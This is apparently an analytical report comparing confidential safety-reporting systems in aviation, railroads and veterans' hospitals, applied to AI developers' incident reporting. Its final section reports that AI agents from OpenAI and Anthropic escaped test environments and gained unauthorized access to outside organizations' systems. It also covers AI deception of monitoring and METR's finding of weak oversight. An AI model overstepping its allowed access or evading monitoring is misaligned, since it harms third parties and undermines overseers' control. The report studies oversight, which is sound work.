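The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* identifies the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, and its failure to review data and act on recommendations, as part of the probable cause. It lists poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. It also cites reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the workload in the tower and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Better use of safety data might have prevented the accident, but so might several other changes.

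The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several concern the handling of safety information:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters occur.
- It should promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in near midair collisions or collision-avoidance commands.
- The Department of Transportation's inspector general should audit data sharing at air traffic facilities and publish the results.
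- The department should appoint an independent panel to examine the air traffic branch's safety culture.
- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters and ask its pilots why they do not file reports.

Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies "unacceptable" in September 2026. The board uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. The most prominent dispute concerned equipment that would let pilots see signals broadcast by nearby aircraft. Homendy said it could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, but the FAA had not committed to requiring it. Shepardson did not report how the board rated the replies on data sharing.

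The FAA said it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing them in six others. It had also issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. In December 2025 its administrator announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, which could bring the air traffic branch closer to the standards that other parts of the FAA follow.

In November 2026 a National Academies committee that Congress had requested reached similar conclusions in *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*. It found that the FAA had not consistently used its information to identify new hazards, or checked whether its fixes worked. The agency had often corrected breaches of procedure without asking what caused them. The committee warned that some of the hazards remained almost two years after the collision, and it wanted Congress to require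 a public safety assessment before the FAA allowed more flights at the airport. The committee built on the NTSB's investigation, so its agreement is only partly independent evidence, but it also made its own discoveries. For example, the Army's risk assessment before the flight had not listed a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. A second report will examine records of close calls involving military aircraft.

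### The law on volunteered safety data

The NTSB wants a public database, but federal law lets the FAA keep much of its safety information secret. Section 40123 of title 49 of the US Code forbids the FAA to disclose volunteered safety information if the administrator finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information, that the information helps the FAA carry out its safety or security responsibilities, and that withholding it is consistent with those responsibilities. Agencies that receive the information from the FAA must also keep it secret.

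Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations sets out the procedure for protecting voluntarily submitted safety information from disclosure. The FAA normally proposes an order, takes comments and then issues a final version. Accepted ASAP reports already have this protection.

The order of October 28, 2026, extends this protection to the US Aviation Safety Team, which brings together existing government and industry groups on airlines, private flying, helicopters and drones. The protection covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether members have carried out recommended improvements. As Ryan explained, it can last indefinitely, but it excludes possible crimes, recklessness and similar misconduct. The FAA may publish de-identified or combined information to explain a new rule or share a safety lesson.

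The case for secrecy still rests on the FAA's argument that companies will share less information if the public might see it. Airports made a similar argument in June 2026, when they sought more candid reports about runway hazards. AVweb's *Poll* (2026) summarized the opposing view that public airports should remain accountable through open records.

The Washington collision, which killed 67 people, strengthens the case against broad secrecy. Investigators could read NASA's de-identified reports in full but received only short summaries of the protected reports, which the FAA had sorted with an AI model. The new order also protects records of meetings and of progress on fixes. Outsiders would need those records to find out whether the team had discussed a hazard and then done nothing.

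Secrecy is much easier to justify for pilots' accounts and airlines' recorder data, which they might stop sharing without it, than for radar data, which the FAA collects whether or not anyone cooperates. The FAA could therefore publish the database that the NTSB recommended without exposing any volunteered reports. Airlines might still object because readers could match the time and place of an encounter to a particular flight, but the airlines could not stop the FAA from collecting the data.

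## Confidential reporting in other countries and industries

The FAA argues that people and companies will report less if the public might read what they write. NASA's system offers little evidence on this because it has always combined a recipient that cannot punish anyone, legal protection for people who report, and warnings and newsletters that show them that someone read their reports. Other countries and industries have kept some of these features and changed others, so their results suggest roughly how much each feature contributes.

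### Denmark's 2001 law

In the 1990s Danish pilots sent safety reports to the Civil Aviation Administration, the country's aviation regulator. The law did not protect the pilots from prosecution or keep their reports from the press. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the regulator to reveal what some reports contained. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007).

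This episode comes close to isolating the effect of publicity. The same authority received the reports before and after, and the main change was that pilots had seen their accounts become public. But Christensen compared only two years, and other changes may have contributed to the fall.

Prosecution seems to have had a similar effect in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a takeoff in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after seeing another airliner being towed across the runway. Three controllers faced criminal charges, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The number of incident reports from controllers then fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Moxon.

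The Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new reporting system, which opened in August 2001. The law requires pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and airports to report specified events, and they can be fined if they don't. Revealing a report is also an offense. People who report within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined over the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) calls this the only Danish law that guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable offense.

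The duty to report and the immunity reinforce each other. Suppose the captain who climbed 600 feet too high was flying over Denmark. The controller must report aircraft that depart from their clearances, so the captain should expect the regulator to hear about the climb. A captain who doesn't report it too breaks the law and forgoes immunity for the original mistake. The incentive to report is weaker for an error that nobody else noticed, because the regulator is unlikely to discover that it went unreported.

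Danish air traffic controllers work for Naviair, the company that runs the country's air traffic control. A supervisor puts the controllers' reports in a locked compartment that only Naviair's safety investigators can open. The investigators may give management a name in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or diminished competence. Naviair can also retrain a controller or take one off duty, but only for safety and not as punishment. Pilots in the American airline programs have often seen little difference between safety measures and punishment.

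Denmark's regulator stated in a 2003 paper for an international conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*, that flight reports had increased by more than 75 percent in the system's first two years. It received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 870 of them (24 percent) concerned air traffic control, and many of these described types of event that had previously gone unreported.

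Part of the increase was probably a recovery from an earlier drop. If flight reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law changed, a 75 percent rise would have brought them back to only about 88 percent of the 1996 level. The new reports from air traffic control are better evidence that the law gave the regulator information it had never had.

Legal protection is the most likely explanation for the Danish results, especially given the collapse in reporting in 1997 and 1998. A separate recipient cannot explain them, because reports still went to the regulator. But the law introduced secrecy, immunity and the duty to report at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the later increase.

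Better feedback had no visible effect on the number of reports. From 2004 the regulator added analysis and an account of its own actions to its annual summaries, but reports averaged about 3,700 a year through early 2007, close to the 2002 figure. The feedback may still have kept people from losing interest in reporting.

After early reports described many events that could have led to runway incursions, the regulator began a campaign against incursions in autumn 2002. Its analysts traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Recorded incursions in Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have caused the initial rise by making people more aware of incursions. The later fall is more encouraging because the total number of reports held steady, though pilots may have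 tired of reporting incursions.

### The European Union and Britain

In 2003 the European Union adopted a directive that called for reporting much like Denmark's. The results were disappointing at first. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, found that safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. One of its officials blamed a lack of legal protection in most European states, according to FlightGlobal.

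Regulation 376/2014 replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015. Unlike a directive, it binds people and companies without each country first passing its own law. It requires aviation workers to report listed events within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has 72 hours to inform a national authority. *Report in order to improve (I)*, a leaflet from Spain's air traffic control company, ENAIRE, explains that the list for air traffic services includes aircraft that come too close together, collision-avoidance commands and prolonged losses of communication. People can report anything else voluntarily.

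Each country chooses which authority receives the reports. It may be the aviation regulator, the accident investigation body or another independent organization. The regulation therefore does not depend on a separate recipient like NASA. Instead it limits what the recipient can do:

- The people who process reports must work independently, and the national database may not contain names.
- Authorities and employers may use the information only for safety, and not to assign blame.
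- A state may not bring a case over an unintended violation that it learned of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this.
- An employer may not penalize an employee on the basis of a report.

These protections rest on a principle called just culture. People should not be punished for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but the regulation does not protect gross negligence or deliberate violations.

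For the captain, the state's protection is more like use immunity than the NASA waiver. If radar also showed the climb, the authority would not have learned of it only from the report, and the regulation would not prevent a case. The captain must also trust someone to distinguish an ordinary lapse from gross negligence, the kind of judgment that divided American judges over the word "inadvertent."

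The regulation also requires companies to analyze the events reported to them, act on the risks they find and tell their staff the results. It strengthened legal protection and follow-up across the whole Union at once, so a rise in reports after 2015 would not show which change caused it. Comparing countries that chose different recipients for the reports would be more informative, since the protections are the same on paper, but the comparison would have to account for differences in traffic and in public trust in the courts.

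Britain kept a version of the regulation after it left the European Union, but aviation workers can also report to a separate body, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), an independent charity that has taken their reports since 1982. Like NASA, CHIRP knows who wrote a report but removes the name before passing on the lesson. It can neither punish anyone nor waive a penalty, so the people who use it must value something other than immunity, such as a way to raise a problem that their employer has ignored. That supports Reynard's view that a system can work without a waiver, at least as a supplement to a mandatory system.

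New Zealand's experience shows how easily a separate recipient of reports can lose its advantage. It set up a system modeled on NASA's, which worked well until it revealed the identity of someone who had reported. Reports then stopped, and an attempt to restart the system several years later failed because it could not guarantee confidentiality. This account comes from *Patient Safety* (Bagian, 2003), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by the head of the veterans' hospitals' safety program. Bagian was arguing for confidentiality, but a single breach could plausibly do this much damage in a small aviation community.

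### American railroads

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety as the FAA does aviation safety, began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007. The system combines NASA's approach with the joint committees of the airline programs. By 2002, the agency had gone a decade without a major improvement in accidents caused by human error, and its database recorded what had happened but not why.

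Railroad workers had particular reasons to keep quiet. Managers relied heavily on discipline. Under a 1908 law, injured workers can collect compensation only by proving that the railroad was negligent. The amount depends on how much each side was to blame, so after an accident the worker and the company each have a financial reason to blame the other.

A worker sends a report to an outside agency. NASA and the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics each received reports during the trial. The agency handles the report much as NASA handles aviation reports, then sends a de-identified account to a peer review team at the railroad. The team usually includes union members, managers and a federal inspector. It looks for causes and recommends fixes to senior managers. Unlike the committee in an airline program, it is not supposed to learn who made the report.

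Some events are impossible to hide, such as a train running through a misaligned switch and damaging it. A worker who promptly tells managers about such an event and also files a report can be protected from discipline. The railroad is also protected from federal penalties for reported events.

The trial took place at Union Pacific's North Platte area, Canadian Pacific's Chicago area, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed each site for five years and compared measurements over time and across the four railroads. Derailments fell by 20 to 41 percent at three of the sites, although at least one decrease was not statistically significant. The largest fall was in derailments caused by human error at one site. At another, derailments fell by 30 percent and injuries by 18 percent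 when the program was heavily used. Workers' views of safety culture improved at all four sites, and disciplinary hearings improved at two.

This is stronger evidence of a safety benefit than NASA has for aviation, because the number of derailments does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. It is still not conclusive, because the evaluators did not assign railroads to the program at random, and other changes at the sites could have reduced derailments. They also chose measures to suit each site, which made it easier to find an improvement. The Volpe Center, a research arm of the Department of Transportation, both ran the trial and led the evaluation.

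Reports prevent derailments only if someone acts on them, so the review teams' fixes are the most likely cause of any real improvement. Ranney and colleagues found that detailed reports helped the teams more than a large number of reports. But because the sites introduced the outside recipient, the protection from discipline and the review teams together, the results cannot show whether workers would have given their employer the same details directly under the same protection. Switching between NASA and the statistics bureau could not answer this either, because neither can discipline a railroad worker.

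The Federal Railroad Administration's *About C3RS* explains that NASA treats every railroad report as confidential, but that only eligible workers at participating railroads are protected from discipline. If workers elsewhere rarely report, confidentiality alone may not be enough to persuade them. However, they might also report rarely because they haven't heard of the program or because they have no review team to act on their reports.

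By 2019, eight railroads were taking part and the number of unions had grown from two to 15, but none of the railroads was dedicated to freight. Both freight railroads from the original trial had left. In March 2023, a month after a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, all the largest freight railroads committed to joining.

Having a trustworthy recipient for reports may do little at first to overcome workers' distrust. One Class I railroad offered the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) to engineers and conductors at three terminals for 12 months, later extended to about 18. NASA's involvement and the promise of protection did not overcome their suspicion, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026). The number of reports varied widely between terminals,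 and reports often lacked the detail that the review teams needed. The evaluators heard about the distrust from team members and safety managers rather than from a survey of workers.

The short schedule probably made matters worse, because the railroad had ended other safety initiatives after a year. The evaluators thought workers would trust the program once they saw that colleagues who reported stayed out of trouble and that their reports led to visible repairs. Legal protection and useful feedback may therefore depend on each other, since workers cannot judge a promise of protection until some of them have relied on it.

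The trial also repeated a failure that preceded the TWA crash in 1974. Each terminal had its own review team, and one team corrected some outdated terminology locally. Its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem but did not recommend a wider correction.

### Veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest integrated health care system in the United States, let its staff report a medical error or close call either to its own patient safety program or to NASA.

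In May 2000 the VA signed an agreement with NASA for a Patient Safety Reporting System copied from the aviation reporting system. It was planned as a three-year experiment costing $8.2 million, according to California Healthline's *Medical Errors*. By March 2002 the VA was introducing it at most of its hospitals and clinics. The VA described NASA's system as a "safety valve" for events that staff would not report anywhere else.

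The internal system grew enormously. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Profile* (2006) gives these yearly totals:

| Fiscal year | Incidents recorded in the VA's internal system |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 257 |
| 2001 | 3,944 |
| 2002 | 37,516 |
| 2003 | 51,690 |
| 2004 | 66,995 |
| 2005 | 74,840 |

The first figures are low partly because the system was new. About 58 percent of the 235,242 incidents came from logs of falls, medication problems, missing patients and self-harm. Colleagues would often notice such events anyway, so the total overstates how readily staff reported mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Even so, the system had recorded more than 427,900 safety reports by January 2009, and the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *About the National Center for Patient Safety* later put the combined total of reports and investigations at more than a million.

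It is unclear how many reports NASA received from VA staff or why the arrangement ended. The VA still had a contract with NASA in January 2009, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems*. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System*, the program's current web page, offers the service to any hospital by prior arrangement and does not mention the VA. The VA may have decided that its internal system left little need for a second one. But NASA's system could have been useful even if it received few reports, because a backup channel is meant for the few people who do not trust the main one.

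The internal system's growth shows that hospital staff will report to their employer in large numbers if they consider the rules fair. Federal law strongly protected VA safety information from disclosure in lawsuits. The VA also promised not to use its investigations to punish anyone, except for crimes, acts under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and purposefully unsafe acts. It avoided words such as "reckless" because courts in different places interpret them differently. Bagian wrote in *The Opportunity of Precursors* that reporting rose 30-fold after the VA adopted these definitions, but acknowledged that he could not prove they caused the increase.

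Feedback improved at about the same time. Under the old system, fewer than half of the VA's in-depth investigations led to any action, which Bagian thought had made staff cynical. Under the new system, more than 99 percent led to action. Either this change or the clearer rules could explain much of the growth in reporting, but their effects can't be separated using the VA's figures.

Bagian rejected Denmark's approach of making reports compulsory. He quoted NASA's Charles Billings as saying that "all reporting is voluntary" in the end, because people choose what to reveal. The Danish figures show that a legal duty need not drive reports away, but they do not refute Billings's point, since Denmark also gave people immunity.

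The VA also benefited from being able to investigate on site, which NASA's aviation analysts could not do. One report described a patient pinned to a magnetic resonance scanner by supposed sandbags that contained magnetic particles. No earlier report had mentioned such a problem. VA staff visited hospitals to see whether it was unusual, found that similar hazards were common and sent a warning to the whole system.

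Trust in the VA's patient safety program varied between facilities under the same national rules. For GAO's *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), auditors interviewed ten randomly chosen doctors and ten nurses at each of four VA facilities. Staff at three facilities generally supported the program, but at the fourth the workplace culture kept many from taking part. With so few interviews, the differences are only suggestive, but legal protection cannot explain them because it was the same at all four. Clinicians pointed to the behavior of local leaders and to whether people could speak openly, such as whether a nurse felt able to contradict a doctor.

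One intensive care nurse reached for liquid Tylenol and found concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill, in the same drawer and in nearly identical packaging. After she reported it, her hospital replaced the liquid with a powder and put up a poster to warn other staff. When she saw the poster, she wondered whether anyone had told the other hospitals. The hospital gave her a gift certificate for the cafeteria, but she told the auditors that she had reported out of professional duty.

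VA staff still had reasons besides discipline to want confidentiality. In surveys and focus groups before the program began, health workers counted shame, embarrassment and damage to their reputation as forms of punishment. An employer cannot waive these as the FAA waives a suspension. The VA now shares a reporting system with military hospitals that lets staff withhold their identity, according to the Military Health System's *Patient Safety Reporting Amazon Web Services* (2026). Staff who do so get some of the protection that NASA once offered, but no one can ask them follow-up questions.

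## Who receives AI developers' incident and evaluation reports

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, report safety problems to regulators, government testing institutes and private evaluators. As of early December 2026, none of these recipients works the way NASA does in aviation safety reporting. California and the European Union require reports of serious incidents, and New York will from January 1, 2027, but all three can also penalize the companies that report. The institutes and private evaluators cannot penalize anyone, but they depend on developers to share information voluntarily.

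### Incident reports and evaluation reports

An incident report describes something that happened, such as the captain's account of the misheard altitude. An evaluation report records what testers found when they examined a model, or whether a reviewer accepts a company's argument that its models are safe. The closest equivalent in aviation is testing a new aircraft before it carries passengers.

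A developer knows when an evaluation is coming and can prepare for it. Incidents can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for, but someone at the company has to notice them and decide to report them.

An evaluator can also end up reporting an incident that its own test caused. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on its trials of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations.

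### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

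Two law firms have described the reporting duty differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that it applies to large frontier developers, while ZwillGen wrote that it applies to all frontier developers. The statute supports ZwillGen's reading. The confusion may come from the penalties, which apply only to large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million).

The law covers four kinds of event:

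- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

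Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. Nobody is hurt, and the other company repairs the damage. California law probably would not require a report unless the agent also deceived its developer. The law mostly covers the equivalent of aviation accidents and leaves out the kind of near misses that make up most of the reports NASA receives.

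The reports can also be brief. They must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the text on the legal site CounselStack. A company could comply without explaining the cause, which is usually the most useful part of a pilot's report.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

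This keeps a report from the public but does not stop the state from using it as evidence. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety rules. An honest incident report could show that the company broke those rules, and SB 53 does not provide the kind of use immunity that covers reports to NASA.

California also requires large developers to send the office a form of evaluation report, which summarizes how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, for example to write code or do research. The bill, which the law firm Sidley has posted, provides a confidential channel for these summaries. The state may learn about dangers from them before anything goes wrong, but the company writes them and decides what to include.

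### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that the duty also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A developer therefore cannot wait until it finishes investigating. The first report may be wrong or incomplete, but the state learns of the event while there may still be time to limit the harm.

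Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The act adopted some of California's main definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The hypothetical break-in would probably fall outside New York's law too.

Under New York's RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, whereas an earlier version would have given the attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The attorney general can still sue. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

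The new office that receives companies' reports is also a regulator, so reporting is not separated from enforcement as it is between NASA and the FAA. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having broad authority to write and enforce rules.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office "without undue delay." The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

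A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds deadlines. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

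The company then has to send updates until it has resolved the incident, and then a final report. It would have five days to report the hypothetical break-in if the breach counted as serious. The code therefore covers some events that cause no deaths or injuries, so it is better suited than SB 53 to catching warnings early.

Companies that follow the code must also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing the model in the EU. The same office therefore receives both the company's argument that a model is safe and any later evidence that the argument was wrong.

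The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. But the Commission may use what it receives in its own enforcement cases, and it has not promised to waive fines for companies that report. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that withholds information the Commission has formally requested also risks a fine.

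The Commission is in much the same position as the FAA in 1975, but without the FAA's offer of leniency. The three governments' arrangements compare as follows:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| How fast? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
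| Who can seek or impose penalties? | Attorney general | Attorney general | The Commission |
| What does the public see? | An annual summary that does not identify companies | Annual reports by the new office | No required publication of individual incident reports |

In all three places the deadline runs from discovery, so it does little about incidents a company has not noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which one of the company's models gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. Anthropic missed the incident in an earlier search and found it only in August. A requirement to report within an hour of discovery would not have revealed it sooner.

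### The American and British testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Department of Commerce agency that sets technical standards and does not regulate. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in August 2024. It cannot fine a developer or compel one to report an incident.

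Testers without enforcement powers can still get problems fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the center had found two security flaws in an OpenAI product, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. This is OpenAI's own account of a success, and the company clearly had an interest in fixing the flaws before criminals found them. A finding that called for a costly delay would be a harder test of the center's influence.

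The UK AI Security Institute has a similar role and also lacks regulatory powers. Its August report is unusually informative because it describes the institute's own testing. On October 23 the institute published a further, independent report, and Anthropic, which made the model, published a separate assessment of the same episode, so readers could compare the two. According to Anthropic, the institute has since changed the standard setup that allowed the model to reach outside systems.

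But the institute knew about this failure because its own staff were running the tests, so the episode does not show that it could learn of a similar one inside a company. Neither institute has a legal right to examine incidents elsewhere, and developers can choose not to disclose them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Private evaluators can sometimes see more. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about the risks those models pose. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It has also published several reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it considers its own models.

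In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. But METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR could not order a correction, but it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

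Anthropic published a redacted version of its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. METR reviewed one part of it in October and another in November.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue aims of their own. The reviewers saw the internal version of the report but no other private evidence. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication but did neither. Anthropic suggested changes, and METR made minor ones that did not change the review's conclusions.

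The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a greater danger. They also concluded from examples in the internal version that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence implied.

METR had much more access for its November work. From August 12 to October 29, it examined test scores for unreleased models, data on how Anthropic trained its models, and figures on staff and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and took no payment. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

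METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

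Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and describe how much its findings depended on it. Comparing the private and public material shows what readers lost:

| Subject | What METR saw | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models | Examples suggesting that monitoring was weaker than it appeared | A report without those examples, and METR's warning about them |
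| How much AI had sped up research by summer 2026 | A best estimate just under a factor of 2, with a statement that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2 | A statement that the figure had not yet reached 2 |
| Recent progress | Internal test scores, training data and interviews | METR's estimate and part of the evidence for it |

The middle row comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubts. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

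METR agreed in a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The company's wording therefore affected whether outsiders saw a warning.

### Who controls the redactions

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

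Anthropic has a reasonable case for some secrecy, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could help competitors and might increase the danger that METR was assessing. But the company also has a commercial interest in hiding its methods, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to release. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not settle this either, since it relied on private evidence without judging whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out of its public report.

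NASA's analysts remove details from a pilot's report to protect the pilot, but here the company under review decided what to remove from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, which limited the company's power because readers at least knew that important evidence was missing.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The announcement also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

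In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that embedded evaluators should report incidents as well as check safety practices, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company for this role, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

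The bank comparison is the weakest part of Amodei's proposal, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence in public, so it is probably not simply protecting the company. Its dependence on Anthropic affects what it gets to see more than what it is willing to write.

The prospect of outside review has also helped to uncover an incident. Anthropic discovered the January break-in while assembling records to share with METR, which led staff to a set of records that their earlier search had missed. The company might have found the break-in eventually anyway.

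Even an evaluator that saw everything would have trouble judging the evidence. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. NASA's analysts shared an understanding of what an altitude deviation was, whereas METR's conclusion that a risk is low is a judgment that other experts may want to repeat using the same evidence.

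### Public incident databases

Anyone can also report an AI incident to the AI Incident Database, a public database run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors mostly work from news stories and other published accounts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news.

These databases have no power to punish anyone, or to protect or reward contributors. An engineer who described the hypothetical break-in would get no waiver of penalties and no protection against being fired. Regulators could read the entry and use it as evidence. Leaving out the engineer's name might not hide their identity if only a few people knew about the event.

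The databases are therefore most useful for tracking events that are already public. They collect and preserve accounts that would otherwise be scattered across news sites, and researchers can search them for patterns. But if only one engineer knows about a near miss, that engineer has almost no reason to report it to them.

### The Commission's inquiries

The incidents of summer 2026 are the first serious test of how the EU will use its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organizations.

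| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that its models gained access to three organizations |
| August 2 | The Commission gains its powers to enforce the rules for these models |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes an assessment of four incidents, including the one from January |
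| October 14 | The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Office has sent requests for information to developers |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies |

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating the two companies. At that stage, the Commission had only requested information. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

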